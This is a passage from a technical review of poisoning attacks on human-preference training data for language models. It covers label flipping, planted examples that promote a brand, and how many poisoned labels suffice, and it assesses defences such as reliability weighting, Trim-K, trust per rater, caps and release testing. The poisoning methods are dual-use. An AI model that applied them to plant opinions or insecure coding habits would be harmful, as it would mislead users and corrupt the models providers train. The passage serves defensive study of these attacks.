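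Wang and colleagues describe the attacker as a hostile annotator, but RankPoison needs access to the whole dataset and a trained reward model. The labels from an annotator who claims to prefer longer answers would be closer to the random flips. Even that annotator would have to supply 5% of all the labels, or about 16,500.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) mathematically analyses the minimum number of preference labels an attacker must flip to produce a particular target model. The analysis uses DPO with a simplified model that scores each answer by a weighted sum of fixed features, and it assumes the attacker knows the data.

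Their main observation is that flipping a label changes the training gradient, the overall direction in which the data push the model, by the same amount whatever the model has learned so far. This is because a flip removes one push and adds the opposite one, and the multipliers of the two always sum to 1, like the 0.007 and 0.993 in the earlier DPO example. The attacker can therefore calculate the effect of every flip in advance.

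The attacker then needs a set of flips whose combined effect cancels the honest data's pull away from the target model. Let $g$ be that pull, measured at the target. One flip can cancel at most $2\beta$ of it, where $\beta$ is the DPO setting that controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. The number of flips $K$ must therefore satisfy

$$K \ge \frac{\lVert g\rVert}{2\beta}$$

Suppose 1,000 identical pairs all carry the same honest label, and the features of the two answers in each pair differ as much as the model allows. Suppose also that the attacker wants the model to end with no more preference between the answers than it started with. The honest pull is then $1{,}000\beta$, and the formula gives at least 500 flips, as expected, since 500 flips would split the labels evenly. With 10,000 such pairs, the attacker would need 5,000 flips.

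This bound is only a minimum, and a successful set of flips may not exist. If no stored pair involves wags, flipping labels can't teach the model about them.

Yang and colleagues tested two algorithms for finding the flips on small samples from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. They flipped some labels, used the resulting model as the target, and checked whether the algorithms could identify which labels to flip. In one test, both algorithms found all seven flips among 50 pairs, and the faster one took about a seventh of a millisecond. Larger tests had ten flips among 401 pairs.

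These targets were reachable by design. The experiments therefore show that an attacker with full knowledge can quickly find a small set of flips if one exists, but not that one exists for a goal an attacker would actually choose, such as promoting a product. The exact calculation also depends on the simplified model, because in a full language model the effect of a flip generally changes during training.

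### Writing whole examples

In *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024), one of the attacker's goals is to promote a product. The attacker adds pairs of answers in which the preferred one mentions a chosen name, such as Coca Cola or Pfizer, positively or negatively. The researchers added 3,500 such pairs to one public dataset and 2,000 to another, equal to 1% and almost 5% of the original data.

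The reward models trained on these data chose the planted answers over good ordinary ones 80–95% of the time, yet their accuracy on clean pairs didn't fall. The researchers then had a language model write 32 answers to each prompt, trained it on the one the reward model scored highest, and repeated this three times. They counted an attack as successful if the share of answers with the planted opinion kept rising and reached at least 10%, and 18 of the 24 attacks succeeded. In ten of the twelve attacks that planted a positive opinion, that opinion appeared in at least 95% of answers. Negative opinions were harder to plant.

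The attacker's planted answers also went into the data used to teach the language model to write answers. This was an important advantage, because a reward model can only reward answers that the language model produces. Baumgärtner and colleagues estimate that an attacker who poisoned only the reward model would probably need the language model to already mention the name in more than about 5% of its answers. The ordinary user in *LLM Hypnosis* has the same problem and solves it by prompting the model to produce the answer they want.

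This advantage may also make the attack easy to notice. Several of the models mentioned the chosen name in almost every answer, even when it was irrelevant. A real attacker would want a subtler method, which the researchers left to future work.

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 language models in eight scenarios and found that larger models weren't always more resistant to poisoning. A provider therefore shouldn't assume that a model larger than those trained in *LLM Hypnosis* would resist the same attack. *PoisonBench* also found a log-linear relationship between the share of poisoned data and the size of the effect. This is consistent with the claim that the number of poisoned items is what matters, because the share and the number rise together when the dataset stays the same size.

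Training for longer doesn't necessarily remove the effect of poisoned data. *DPOison-VL* (2026) reports that an attack on a small model that handles images and text, with 8% of the training data poisoned, remained effective through five passes over the data. But each pass included the poisoned pairs, so the result doesn't show whether later training on clean data would remove the effect.

### How many poisoned labels an attack needs

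*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) appears to show that attackers need a large number of labels. Yang and colleagues cite it as showing that an attacker who adds examples must add a number proportional to the size of the original dataset. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) describes the result more cautiously, as a proof that an attacker may need a large poisoned set, and contrasts it with the small sets of flipped labels that Yang and colleagues look for.

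Nika and colleagues prove something weaker than the first of these descriptions. Their attacker knows everything about the data and the training method, can write pairs with any desired features, and wants the model to behave in a particular way across all prompts. They prove that a certain number of added pairs is enough, and that this number grows in proportion to the clean data. They don't prove that the attacker needs that many, so 100 pairs might work even where the proof shows that 10,000 are enough.

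They also prove a minimum for DPO, which behaves differently. If there are $n$ clean pairs, the attacker needs at least about

$$3.6\,\lambda d^2 - n$$

added pairs. Here $d$ is how far the target model's parameters are from the starting model's, after allowing for some error, and $\lambda$ is the strength of an extra penalty for moving away from the starting point. With $\lambda = 1$ and $d = 50$, the minimum is about 8,000 when there are 1,000 clean pairs. When there are 10,000, the formula gives a negative number, so it places no limit on the attacker at all.

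The minimum falls as the clean dataset grows because the proof, in effect, allows for every clean pair helping the attacker. Nika and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is useful only if the clean dataset is small or the target is far from the starting model, but they argue that real attackers usually have distant targets. That seems reasonable for an attacker who wants to change a model's overall behaviour, but less so for one who wants to plant a single false claim.

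The proof therefore doesn't conflict with the 100 poisoned items in *LLM Hypnosis*. The studies also differ in what the attacker controls and what counts as success:

| Study | Attacker controls | Goal | Poisoned items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Labels, with the whole dataset visible | Longer answers | 5% of about 330,000 labels |
| Yang and colleagues | Labels, with the whole dataset visible | A target model known to be reachable | 7 of 50 or 10 of 401 labels |
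| Hillel and colleagues | Prompts and ratings | One false claim or one coding habit | 100–200, or thousands for false facts in open-ended answers |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Whole examples | Frequent praise or criticism of a chosen name | 2,000–3,500 added pairs |
| Nika and colleagues | Whole examples | Chosen behaviour on all prompts | No more than a number proportional to the clean data |

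The simplified model used in both theoretical papers suggests that the number of hostile labels an attacker needs should grow with the number of honest labels that bear directly on the question. If there are 1,000 such honest labels, the attacker needs about 1,000 opposing labels to reach a tie, and if there are 10,000, the attacker needs about 10,000. Honest labels whose features are unrelated to the question have no effect on the answer, so adding more of them doesn't make the attack any harder. Hillel and colleagues explain their results the same way. Subjects overlap more in a real language model, so unrelated feedback may offer slightly more protection there.

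The effect of a small number of ratings is still uncertain. There is good evidence that a few hundred are enough for two-option tests and for one coding flaw in a small model trained with KTO. The evidence is poor for models trained with DPO and for false facts in ordinary conversation, which is what most people would worry about.

Counting how many independent users have rated answers on each subject would be more useful to a provider than counting its total ratings. Ten thousand ratings of recipes do little to protect answers about an obscure company's finances. The provider should be most suspicious where a handful of accounts supply nearly all the feedback.

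## Limiting the harm done by wrong labels and unreliable raters

A provider usually can't tell from a single label whether the user made a mistake, lied or has an unusual preference. It can still decide how much each label, and each person, influences training. That decision depends on assumptions about where the errors come from, and a defence designed for careless users can make a deliberate attack worse.

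### Correcting the loss for random errors

Careless clicks are the simplest case. Assume every label has the same chance $e$ of being wrong, independently of the others. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) changes the DPO loss so that these errors cancel out on average. Let $L(\text{stated})$ be the ordinary loss for a pair as the user labelled it, and $L(\text{reversed})$ the loss with the two answers swapped. We need weights $a$ and $b$ such that $aL(\text{stated})+bL(\text{reversed})$ equals, on average, the loss for the correct label.

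Since the stated label is correct with probability $1-e$, the average is

$$\big[(1-e)a+eb\big]\,L(\text{correct})+\big[ea+(1-e)b\big]\,L(\text{incorrect})$$

The coefficient of $L(\text{correct})$ has to be 1 and the coefficient of $L(\text{incorrect})$ has to be 0. Solving for $a$ and $b$ gives the corrected loss:

$$\hat{L}=\frac{(1-e)\,L(\text{stated})-e\,L(\text{reversed})}{1-2e}$$

At $e=0.2$, the weights are 1.33 and −0.33.

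The correction works on the labels as a group and doesn't identify which ones are wrong. In the earlier DPO example, a correct label had a multiplier of about 0.007 and a wrong one about 0.993. If ten users label that pair, eight correctly and two wrongly, the two wrong labels easily outweigh the eight correct ones. The corrected loss changes the multipliers to 0.340 and 1.327, so the correct labels total 2.72 and the wrong ones 2.65. This leaves a net 0.067 in the correct direction, the same as ten correct labels would give under ordinary DPO.

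Each wrong label therefore does more damage than before, and the method relies on enough correct labels to make up for it. This makes it a poor choice for a model fitted to one person's five labels. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the expected loss in quality shrinks with the number of labels $n$ at a rate of

$$\frac{1}{1-2e}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters. By this bound, the same accuracy takes 2.8 times as many labels at $e=0.2$ as with no errors, and 6.3 times as many at $e=0.3$. The proof uses a simplified model and assumes that the developer knows $e$.

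Conservative DPO, an older method, adds the reversed loss, whereas the corrected version subtracts it. Suppose users would pick the better answer 90% of the time if they made no slips. With 20% of labels flipped, that answer wins only 74% of comparisons. Given enough data, ordinary DPO learns a preference of 74%, conservative DPO learns 64%, and the corrected loss recovers the original 90%.

### Guessing the error rate wrongly

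In practice nobody knows $e$, and Ray Chowdhury and colleagues choose it by testing several values on held-out data. The corrected loss turns an observed preference $q$ into $(q-e)/(1-2e)$, so the cost of a wrong guess is easy to work out. With the same observed preference of 74%, the results are:

| Assumed error rate | Preference the model learns |
|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary DPO) | 74% |
| 10% | 80% |
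| 20% (correct) | 90% |
| 26% | 100% |
| 30% | 110%, which is impossible |

Guessing low is safer. A guess that is too low leaves some of the error in place, but one that is too high can leave the loss with no minimum, so the model becomes more extreme for as long as training continues.

A builder could also easily set $e$ too high by using the flip rate of about 20% estimated earlier from people's repeated choices. That rate includes close calls, which the Bradley–Terry model already accounts for. Since $e$ covers only the errors on top of those, using the flip rate would overcorrect.

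Using a single error rate can also give wrong corrections when some users make more mistakes than others. If half of the labels come from careful users who make mistakes 5% of the time and half from hurried users who make them 35% of the time, the average error rate is 20%. The correction then works on subjects where each group supplies half of the labels, but not on subjects that only one group rates. Suppose the better answer's true win rate is 90%. On a subject that only careful users rate, it wins 86% of the labelled comparisons, and the formula again gives an impossible 110%. On a subject that only hurried users rate, it wins 62%, and the formula gives 70%.

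### Weighting each comparison separately

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, avoid a single error rate by giving every comparison its own weight $w$ between 0 and 1. If the model gives probability $p$ to the preference that the user stated, the method treats the probability of seeing that label as

$$wp+(1-w)(1-p)$$

At $w=1$, this is ordinary DPO. At $w=0.5$, the label has no effect, and at $w=0$ it counts fully for the other answer. The method, RW-DPO, works as follows:

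1. Train the model with ordinary DPO, giving every label a weight of 1.
2. Compare each label with the model's own ranking. Keep the weight at 1 if the two agree or disagree only slightly, and lower it if they disagree strongly.
3. Train again with the new weights, and repeat.

A penalty for lowering weights stops the method from dismissing every label that the model fits badly. The penalty levels off, so a label that the model contradicts strongly enough can be fully reversed.

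There is a limit to how well any method can find wrong labels this way. Luo and colleagues consider someone who knows exactly how much better one answer is than the other, and who starts out thinking a label is as likely to be flipped as not. If the gap in value is $d$, this person's chance of misjudging the label is at least $1/(1+e^{|d|})$, where $e$ is now the constant 2.718. This minimum is 27% for a gap of 1 and 0.7% for a gap of 5. Finding every flip among 10,000 labels would require a gap of about 9 or more on every pair. Wrong labels on pairs of nearly equal value therefore can't be identified reliably, though they also matter least.

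In simulations where only clear-cut labels were flipped, RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flipped labels and less than 1% of the correct ones. It was much less accurate with a real language model. Luo and colleagues flipped some labels at random in a set of 19,852 comparisons, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. A separate reward model compared its answers with those of a model trained by DPO on the original labels. In the table, 50% means the two models were equally good. The conservative and noise-corrected methods both received the true flip rate. PLC-DPO is another recent method that adjusts each comparison.

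| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Conservative DPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| Noise-corrected DPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

Conservative DPO did worse than no correction, as the calculation above predicts. The noise-corrected loss helped, but its score still fell ten points at a 30% flip rate, perhaps because it needs many more labels when errors are common.

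RW-DPO and PLC-DPO kept their win rates as the flips increased, most likely because giving less weight to labels that strongly conflict with the model's predictions stops it from overfitting, whether or not those labels are wrong. Neither method was good at singling out the flips. RW-DPO flagged about 30% of the wrong labels and 11–13% of the correct ones, so out of 1,000 labels with 200 flips, it would flag about 60 wrong labels and nearly 100 correct ones. PLC-DPO adjusted flipped and correct labels in proportion to their numbers, yet it performed just as well. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when there were no flips.

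One clear advantage of these weights over assuming a fixed error rate is that they add little estimation error when the labels are clean. In simulations without flipped labels, the estimation error was 0.162 for ordinary DPO, 0.178 for RW-DPO and 0.445 for the noise-corrected loss.

The weights in RW-DPO depend entirely on the model's own ranking, but a provider may have other evidence about how strong a preference was. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses response times, because quick choices often indicate strong preferences. Some people answer faster than others, so the method compares times only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those from one person. In tests with simulated response times, it needed 61–83% as much data as the ordinary Bradley–Terry approach to do equally well. Response times could help with honest close calls, but an attacker could make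 a false preference look strong by answering quickly.

### How much random error a reward model tolerates

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model on increasingly noisy labels. Annotators had graded pairs of answers on a seven-level scale, from one answer being much better, through a tie, to the other being much better. The researchers replaced a growing share of these grades with random ones and measured how often the model ranked pairs correctly on two standard tests.

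Replacing 25% of the grades at random reverses only about 11% of the preferences, because only three of the seven possible replacements reverse a given preference. One makes it a tie, and the other three leave its direction unchanged.

| Grades replaced | Preferences reversed (estimate) | Accuracy on RewardBench | Accuracy on RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
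| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

The model trained with 25% random grades matched the clean one on RM-Bench but was about four points less accurate on RewardBench, although Afsharrad and colleagues describe the two models as matching. The drop may be partly chance, since results varied by a similar amount in another test, where accuracy was 84.6% when every grade was moved up or down one level and 80.8% when three quarters of them were. A one-level shift can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it, so it is not surprising that the model still performed well in that test.

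A reward model can tolerate a fair amount of random error, losing about nine points on RewardBench when a fifth of the preferences are reversed. This applies to general accuracy when the errors are spread evenly over the data.

### Why targeted errors are worse

Suppose 10,000 labels are spread evenly over 100 subjects, and everyone prefers the same answer on each subject. If 1,000 labels are flipped at random, each subject has about 90 correct labels and 10 wrong ones, so the majority is still right on every subject. An attacker who can choose which labels to flip needs only 51 to reverse the majority on one subject, and can reverse 19 subjects with 1,000. Reversing just one requires flipping about half a percent of the labels and lowers average accuracy by one percentage point, which a general test would probably miss.

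The noise-corrected loss makes this worse. Suppose an attacker flips 70 of the 100 labels on one subject and the developer assumes a 10% error rate throughout. The correct answer has 30% support, which the formula lowers to 25% because it treats the honest minority as noise.

Luo and colleagues found a similar effect in simulations where errors depend on a feature of the answers, such as length. They measured the angle between each method's estimated preference and the true one. For ordinary DPO, the angle was about 9 degrees with correct labels, 22 with random flips and 34 with flips tied to an irrelevant feature. RW-DPO had the smallest angle of the seven methods with these targeted flips, but still 32 degrees. The proof that RW-DPO works assumes that the initial DPO model points roughly in the right direction, and targeted flips can make this assumption false.

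### Removing the most influential pairs

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* proposes Trim-K, a defence against label flips chosen by an attacker. Trim-K removes the $K$ pairs whose labels could change training the most if flipped, where $K$ is the greatest number of flips the developer expects, and trains on the rest. It doesn't try to work out which labels are false. In the simplified model that Yang and colleagues used to count an attacker's flips, the largest effect a flip can have depends on how much the features of the two answers differ, so a developer can calculate it for every pair in advance.

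For example, suppose flipping any one of 50 pairs in a set of 1,000 would shift training by 1 unit, and flipping any other pair would shift it by 0.1. An attacker who can flip 50 pairs can shift training by 50 units. After Trim-K removes the 50 most influential pairs, the same attacker can shift it by at most 5. The developer loses those 50 pairs whether or not anyone attacked, and they are likely to be among the most informative. A softer version keeps them but gives them less weight.

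The researchers tested both versions on 160,000 pairs of forum answers with 30% of the labels flipped, which they call a stress test rather than a realistic level. They used KL divergence, where 0 means no difference, to measure how far each model's choices differed from those of a model trained on clean labels. When the attacker flipped the most influential pairs, the divergence was 0.155 with ordinary DPO, 0.018 with Trim-K and 0.064 with the softer version.

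Trim-K was much less effective against an attacker who chose flips to move the model towards a particular target. With an added penalty for moving away from the starting model, it lowered the divergence only from 0.130 to 0.118. Such an attacker doesn't need the most influential pairs and can instead flip many that each have less influence but push the model in the same direction. In tests with fewer flips, Trim-K's removal of good data sometimes did more harm than the attack.

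The guarantee also fails if there are more than $K$ flips. It covers only changes to the labels of stored pairs, so it doesn't apply when an ordinary user adds new items to the data by writing prompts about an invented animal and rating the answers.

### Learning which raters to believe

One slip looks much like one lie, but a person's whole record is more informative. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, learn a trust value $t_i$ for each rater along with the reward model. The chance that rater $i$ prefers A to B is

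$$\sigma\big(t_i(r_A-r_B)\big)$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of the two answers. This is the Bradley–Terry model with a separate consistency parameter for each person, which can be negative. The method believes raters with positive trust, ignores those near zero, and reverses the labels of those with negative trust.

Training adjusts each rater's trust until the formula fits their past choices. If the current reward model scores A 2 points above B on every pair, a rater who picks A 73% of the time gets a trust of 0.5. One who picks at random gets 0, and one who picks B 73% of the time gets −0.5.

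The method judges raters by the reward model while learning the reward model from the same raters. Reversing every reward and every trust value leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the data alone can't show which group of raters is honest. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this ambiguity by starting with equal trust in every rater and a reward model that assigns equal rewards. The first training step is then roughly a majority vote, and later steps reinforce its outcome.

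In simulations with three reliable raters and one hostile rater who always opposed them, the method found the right reward in all 200 runs. With one reliable rater and three hostile ones, it found the reversed reward in all 200. When the reward model started with large random preferences, the method succeeded in only 36% of runs with three reliable raters. With ten raters, it succeeded about 99% of the time whenever reliable raters outnumbered hostile ones. Random raters made little difference unless there were many of them and the numbers of reliable and hostile raters were nearly equal.

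Hosseini and colleagues also used the method to train simulated robots, with one of four raters always hostile. In one task, their robot swept an object into a hole about 85% of the time, roughly twice as often as a robot trained with the best competing method. They didn't test language models.

Each simulated rater in the first experiments gave 256 labels, but most chatbot users give only a few, so their reliability is harder to judge. Suppose careful raters agree with a good reward model 80% of the time and people who click at random agree 50% of the time. A rule that accepts anyone who agrees with the model on at least seven of ten labels will reject 12% of the careful raters and accept 17% of the random ones.

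A hostile user can also be honest most of the time. When the simulated adversary lied in only some of its labels, the method assigned it a trust value near zero or slightly positive, and so discounted its labels without reversing them. An attacker who lies on only one subject would still look very reliable, so the false ratings would count almost fully. Estimating trust separately for each subject would help, but it would require even more labels per person, and Hosseini and colleagues leave it to future work.

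### Helpers and trolls

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, compared judging labels one at a time with judging users by all their labels. They trained a small model on 200 labelled examples, about ten per user, to classify messages as safe or unsafe. Half the training data came from "helpers", who labelled correctly, and half from simulated trolls.

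All of the defences begin by dividing the data into parts and predicting the labels in each part with a model trained on the others. The developer can then remove single labels that contradict the predictions, remove everything from users whose labels contradict them too often, or do both. The table gives the final model's error rate in percent:

| Behaviour of the trolls | No defence | Remove labels | Remove users | Remove both |
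|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trolls | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Reverse 80% of their labels | 31 | 19 | 23 | 12 |
| Mark everything safe | 21 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Label carelessly | 16 | 8 | 13 | 8 |
| Write only subtle abuse and mark it safe | 21 | 31 | 38 | 28 |

Removing both was best or tied for best against the first three kinds of troll, and lost only one percentage point when there were no trolls. This method uses users' records to identify repeat offenders and the check on single labels to find errors from everyone else.

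When the trolls wrote only subtle abuse, every version made the model worse. This included removing whole users, even though every example removed in that test came from a troll. Correctly detecting some of the bad data therefore doesn't guarantee a better model, so a builder has to check the trained model too.

Ju and colleagues also tested the methods on real conversations with BlenderBot 3, Meta's public chatbot. Paid reviewers judged 31% of users' messages to be of poor quality, and 42% of those (about 13% of all messages) to be rude or inappropriate. On 527 messages that reviewers had checked, considering a user's other messages again improved detection of bad messages, but this test didn't involve users' ratings of answers.

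### Users who exaggerate

Some users mislead a system without meaning harm. A user who finds the shared model slightly too informal might give every informal answer the worst possible rating, to try to move the model further than an honest rating would. A learning method is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences.

Unlike the mean, the median can be strategyproof, which means that no user can bring the result closer to what they want by misreporting their preference. Suppose five users want levels of formality of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 on a ten-point scale. Both the mean and the median are 5. If the user who wants 7 claims to want 10, the mean rises to 5.6 and the median stays at 5. She can change the median only by claiming a level below 5, which moves it away from what she wants.

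Real preferences have more than one dimension, and making a method strategyproof can then greatly worsen its performance. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with existing methods, one strategic person among $k$ can make the model substantially misaligned. It also shows that any strategyproof method must perform $k$ times worse than the best possible model. This is presumably a worst case, since the paper also proposes a median-based algorithm that is approximately strategyproof and approaches the best model as people and data increase. That result requires the data to cover the relevant answers well enough.

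The median has a drawback even in the simple example, because it ignores how much people care. If three users want a formality of 4 and two want 10, the median is 4, however strongly those two feel.

### Caps and fake accounts

Caps limit how much one account can contribute. If 100 users give ten labels each and one account gives 500, that account supplies 33% of the data. A cap of ten labels per account reduces its share to 1%.

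Fifty fake accounts with ten labels each bring the attacker back to 33%. In general, if $H$ honest accounts each reach the cap, an attacker who wants a share $s$ of the data needs

$$\frac{s}{1-s}\,H$$

accounts. A cap therefore protects the model only if accounts are hard to create. A provider could train only on ratings from paying customers or from accounts that have been in normal use for some time, but this also excludes honest newcomers and people who can't pay.

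Honest feedback dilutes an attack only if it concerns the subject under attack. If three users have each rated one answer about an obscure company, an attacker who uses all ten permitted labels on that company supplies 77% of the feedback about it. A cap of one label per account on each subject reduces this to 25%, but an attacker with three accounts can still match the honest users. The provider should therefore also ignore feedback on a subject until enough independent accounts have contributed. This will make the shared model learn more slowly about subjects that few people ask about.

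A cap also wastes data from users who give a lot of feedback. If the cap is 10 labels and a user gives 500, the provider can instead keep all 500 with a weight of 0.02 each. This gives the user the same total influence as the cap would, but averages out more of the random errors.

### Telling a minority from an attack

Most of these methods treat disagreement as a sign of error, so they may silence people whose preferences are sincere but unusual. Suppose that 90% of users like tables in technical answers, while the other 10% use screen readers and find tables tiresome to listen to. All of them label accurately. Here is how each defence would treat the labels against tables:

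- The noise-corrected loss with an assumed error rate of 10% would turn 90% support for tables into 100%, as though the minority didn't exist.
- RW-DPO would reduce the weight of their labels, or even reverse them, if the model's preference for tables was strong enough.
- Removing users who often disagree would exclude those who mainly rate layout, along with their labels on every other subject.
- A trust value for each rater could become negative for the same people, and the method would then count their votes against tables as votes for them.
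- A median would hardly change whether they took part or not.

Trim-K and caps don't have this bias, because they don't depend on which answer the user preferred. They can still affect a minority indirectly, for instance when a small group supplies most of the feedback on the subjects it cares about.

The objection is weaker if it concerns only the shared model's default behaviour, because ordinary training will also favour tables if one style has to be the default for everyone. The loss is more serious when a model could have learned to leave out tables for people who mention a screen reader, but the defence removed the labels that would have taught it to. The experiments above mostly used artificial bad labels and counted disagreement as error, so they don't show how often this would happen with real users.

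Account history can help distinguish a minority with a sincere preference from a group of fake accounts. Sincere users will probably have accounts of different ages and ask about many things, whereas fake accounts are likely to be new and to concentrate on one subject. These clues can mislead, since an advocacy group's campaign may look like an attack and a patient attacker can build up a normal history. Hosseini and colleagues mention an earlier method, Crowd-PrefRL, that can identify minority viewpoints, but in its tests every user labelled every question, which chatbot users don't do.

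It may be more useful to treat disagreements about facts differently from disagreements about taste. Software can test whether a script checks a website's security certificate, so a provider can safely overrule ratings that favour scripts with the check switched off, even if the raters are sincere. On matters of taste, such as whether an answer should contain a table, the provider should keep sincere labels and use them to learn what different users prefer. Before removing anyone's feedback, it can compare how often the filter would exclude users in different groups, such as those who write in a particular language. A much higher rate in one group suggests that the filter is detecting a difference in preferences.

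#### What per-user models change

A personalised system can avoid outvoting the minority by letting each person's ratings affect only the answers that person gets. The screen-reader users can then have plain text while everyone else has tables. Dishonest ratings would mostly harm the person who gave them. Users would also have no reason to exaggerate, since claiming to want more formality than they do would only get them answers they don't like.

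But per-user models usually share some parts. In Lee and colleagues' design, each user's reward is a weighted mix of styles learned from everybody's labels. If a filter removes the labels of people who dislike tables before the system learns those styles, the mix may not include a plain-text style, whatever weights a user is given. The shared parts also remain open to attack.

Per-user models also do not help people who have given little feedback. New users get the default, which reflects the majority, and a few labels from one person may well contain mistakes. Users can sincerely prefer responses that are bad for them, such as flattery, so the limits on quality and safety still have to apply to everyone.

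A sensible rule is to decide separately whether a label may affect the shared model and whether it may affect the personal model of the user who gave it. A provider that doubts a label about taste can leave it out of the shared model but still use it for that user.

### Choosing between the defences

| Defence | Main assumption | Errors it handles | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-corrected loss | Every label has the same known error rate | Random slips | Needs more labels, and overcorrects if the assumed rate is too high |
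| Weight for each comparison | The first trained model is mostly right | Labels that strongly contradict the model | Discounts many correct labels and some sincere minorities |
| Trim-K | The number of flips is below a known limit | Flips of the most influential stored labels | Loses informative pairs even when nobody attacks |
| Trust for each rater | Reliable raters outnumber hostile ones, and people behave consistently | Raters who are random or always hostile | Needs many labels per person, and may reverse a minority's votes |
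| Removing suspicious users and labels | The remaining data can train a good detector | Trolls who often mislabel | Loses some good data, and can backfire against subtle abuse |
| Median across people | There are enough people and the data cover the relevant answers | Exaggeration | Ignores how strongly people feel |
| Caps | Accounts are hard to fake | A few very active accounts | Reduces the influence of honest heavy users |
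| Per-user models | Each person gives enough feedback | Sincere disagreement | Leaves new users with the default and the shared parts exposed |

Caps by account and subject are the best place to start, because they need few resources and don't require the provider to judge anyone's opinion. Weights for each comparison are a reasonable addition where errors are mostly random. They did well in the one language-model test described here and reduced performance only slightly on clean data. The noise-corrected loss is harder to recommend unless the provider has measured the error rate. Trust values make more sense for paid annotators, who each give hundreds of labels, than for the public.

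None of these methods work on a subject where hostile raters outnumber honest ones, because the honest labels then look like the errors. The provider needs evidence other than the ratings. For the insecure script, it could run a program that looks for the missing certificate check. For claims about an obscure company, it could pay people it trusts to check the answers, or exclude public ratings on that subject from training.

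## Testing before release, monitoring and undoing damage

A release test has to count both the false updates a system accepts and the genuine ones it refuses, because an assistant that never updates a profile will block every planted preference but also ignore every user who changes her mind. The test has to report the two counts separately, since a single accuracy figure can hide a high error rate on one of them. If a test contains 950 genuine changes and 50 planted ones, a system that accepts everything is right 95% of the time even though it blocks none of the planted changes.

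### A test plan for profiles

The test should cover at least these five situations:

| Situation | What the testers do | Mistakes to count |
|---|---|---|
| Users who never change | Run several weeks of conversation with fixed preferences | Any change to those preferences |
| Users who change | State a change, hint at one, or limit it to one kind of task | Changes the system misses or applies too widely |
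| Harmless noise | Add misclicks, sarcasm, hurried complaints and pasted error messages | Lasting updates from passing remarks |
| Outside attackers | Plant claims in web pages, emails, pasted text and links that fill in a prompt | Claims the system stores, and claims that change a later answer |
| An adaptive attacker | Let someone who knows the defence choose the wording, timing and channel | The same, counted per attempt and per attacker |

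The last row matters because CAPTURE was much weaker against an attacker who knew how it worked.

Testers should check later answers as well as stored entries, because a correct profile doesn't guarantee a correct answer. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested memory systems on users who had updated a preference. One system, A-Mem, retrieved both the old and new preferences in 98.6% of cases, but the Qwen3-8B model using it answered only 24% of those cases correctly.

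If the assistant asks users to confirm changes, some simulated users should click "yes" without reading. The builder should set a limit for each kind of mistake before seeing any results. Otherwise, the builder may be tempted to use a good result on one kind to excuse a bad result on another.

### How many attempts a test needs

Suppose testers try 50 attacks and none succeeds. If the true success rate is $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{50}$. The highest rate that 95% confidence still allows is the one that makes this chance 5%:

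$$(1-p)^{50}=0.05, \qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058$$

So the true success rate could be as high as about 6%, and at that rate an attacker who made 12 attempts would succeed at least once about half the time. A single success in the 50 test attempts would raise the upper limit to 9.1%.

If none of $n$ attacks succeeds, the upper 95% confidence limit on the success rate is roughly $3/n$. It therefore takes about 300 attacks without a success to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

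Fifty paraphrases of one attack provide much less evidence than 50 different attacks, because they tend to succeed or fail together. The same is true of repeated questions about one situation. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) collected 200 answers per model and condition from 100 scenarios, and estimated the margins of error by resampling whole scenarios instead of single answers. Even a large sample doesn't show how a system would handle kinds of attack that the testers didn't think of.

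Measuring how often a system follows genuine updates also requires a large sample. If a system follows 80 of 100 updates, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, so the test can't distinguish a system that follows 80% from one that follows 85%. With 400 updates, the margin is about 4 points.

### Questions a profile shouldn't affect

Even a genuine preference can make a model's answer worse. Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* with PERG, a benchmark of about 7,200 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, common sense and academic subjects. They asked each question with and without a style preference, such as wanting concise answers or historical context, that should not change which option is correct.

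They used four measures. The first three cover only questions that the model answered correctly without a preference:

- Breakage rate is the share that the model gets wrong once it has the preference.
- Alignment failure is the share where it ignores the preference, as judged by GPT-4o-mini.
- Robustness error is the share with either problem.
- Performance variation takes all the questions the model answered correctly in at least one of the two conditions, and gives the share it didn't answer correctly in both.

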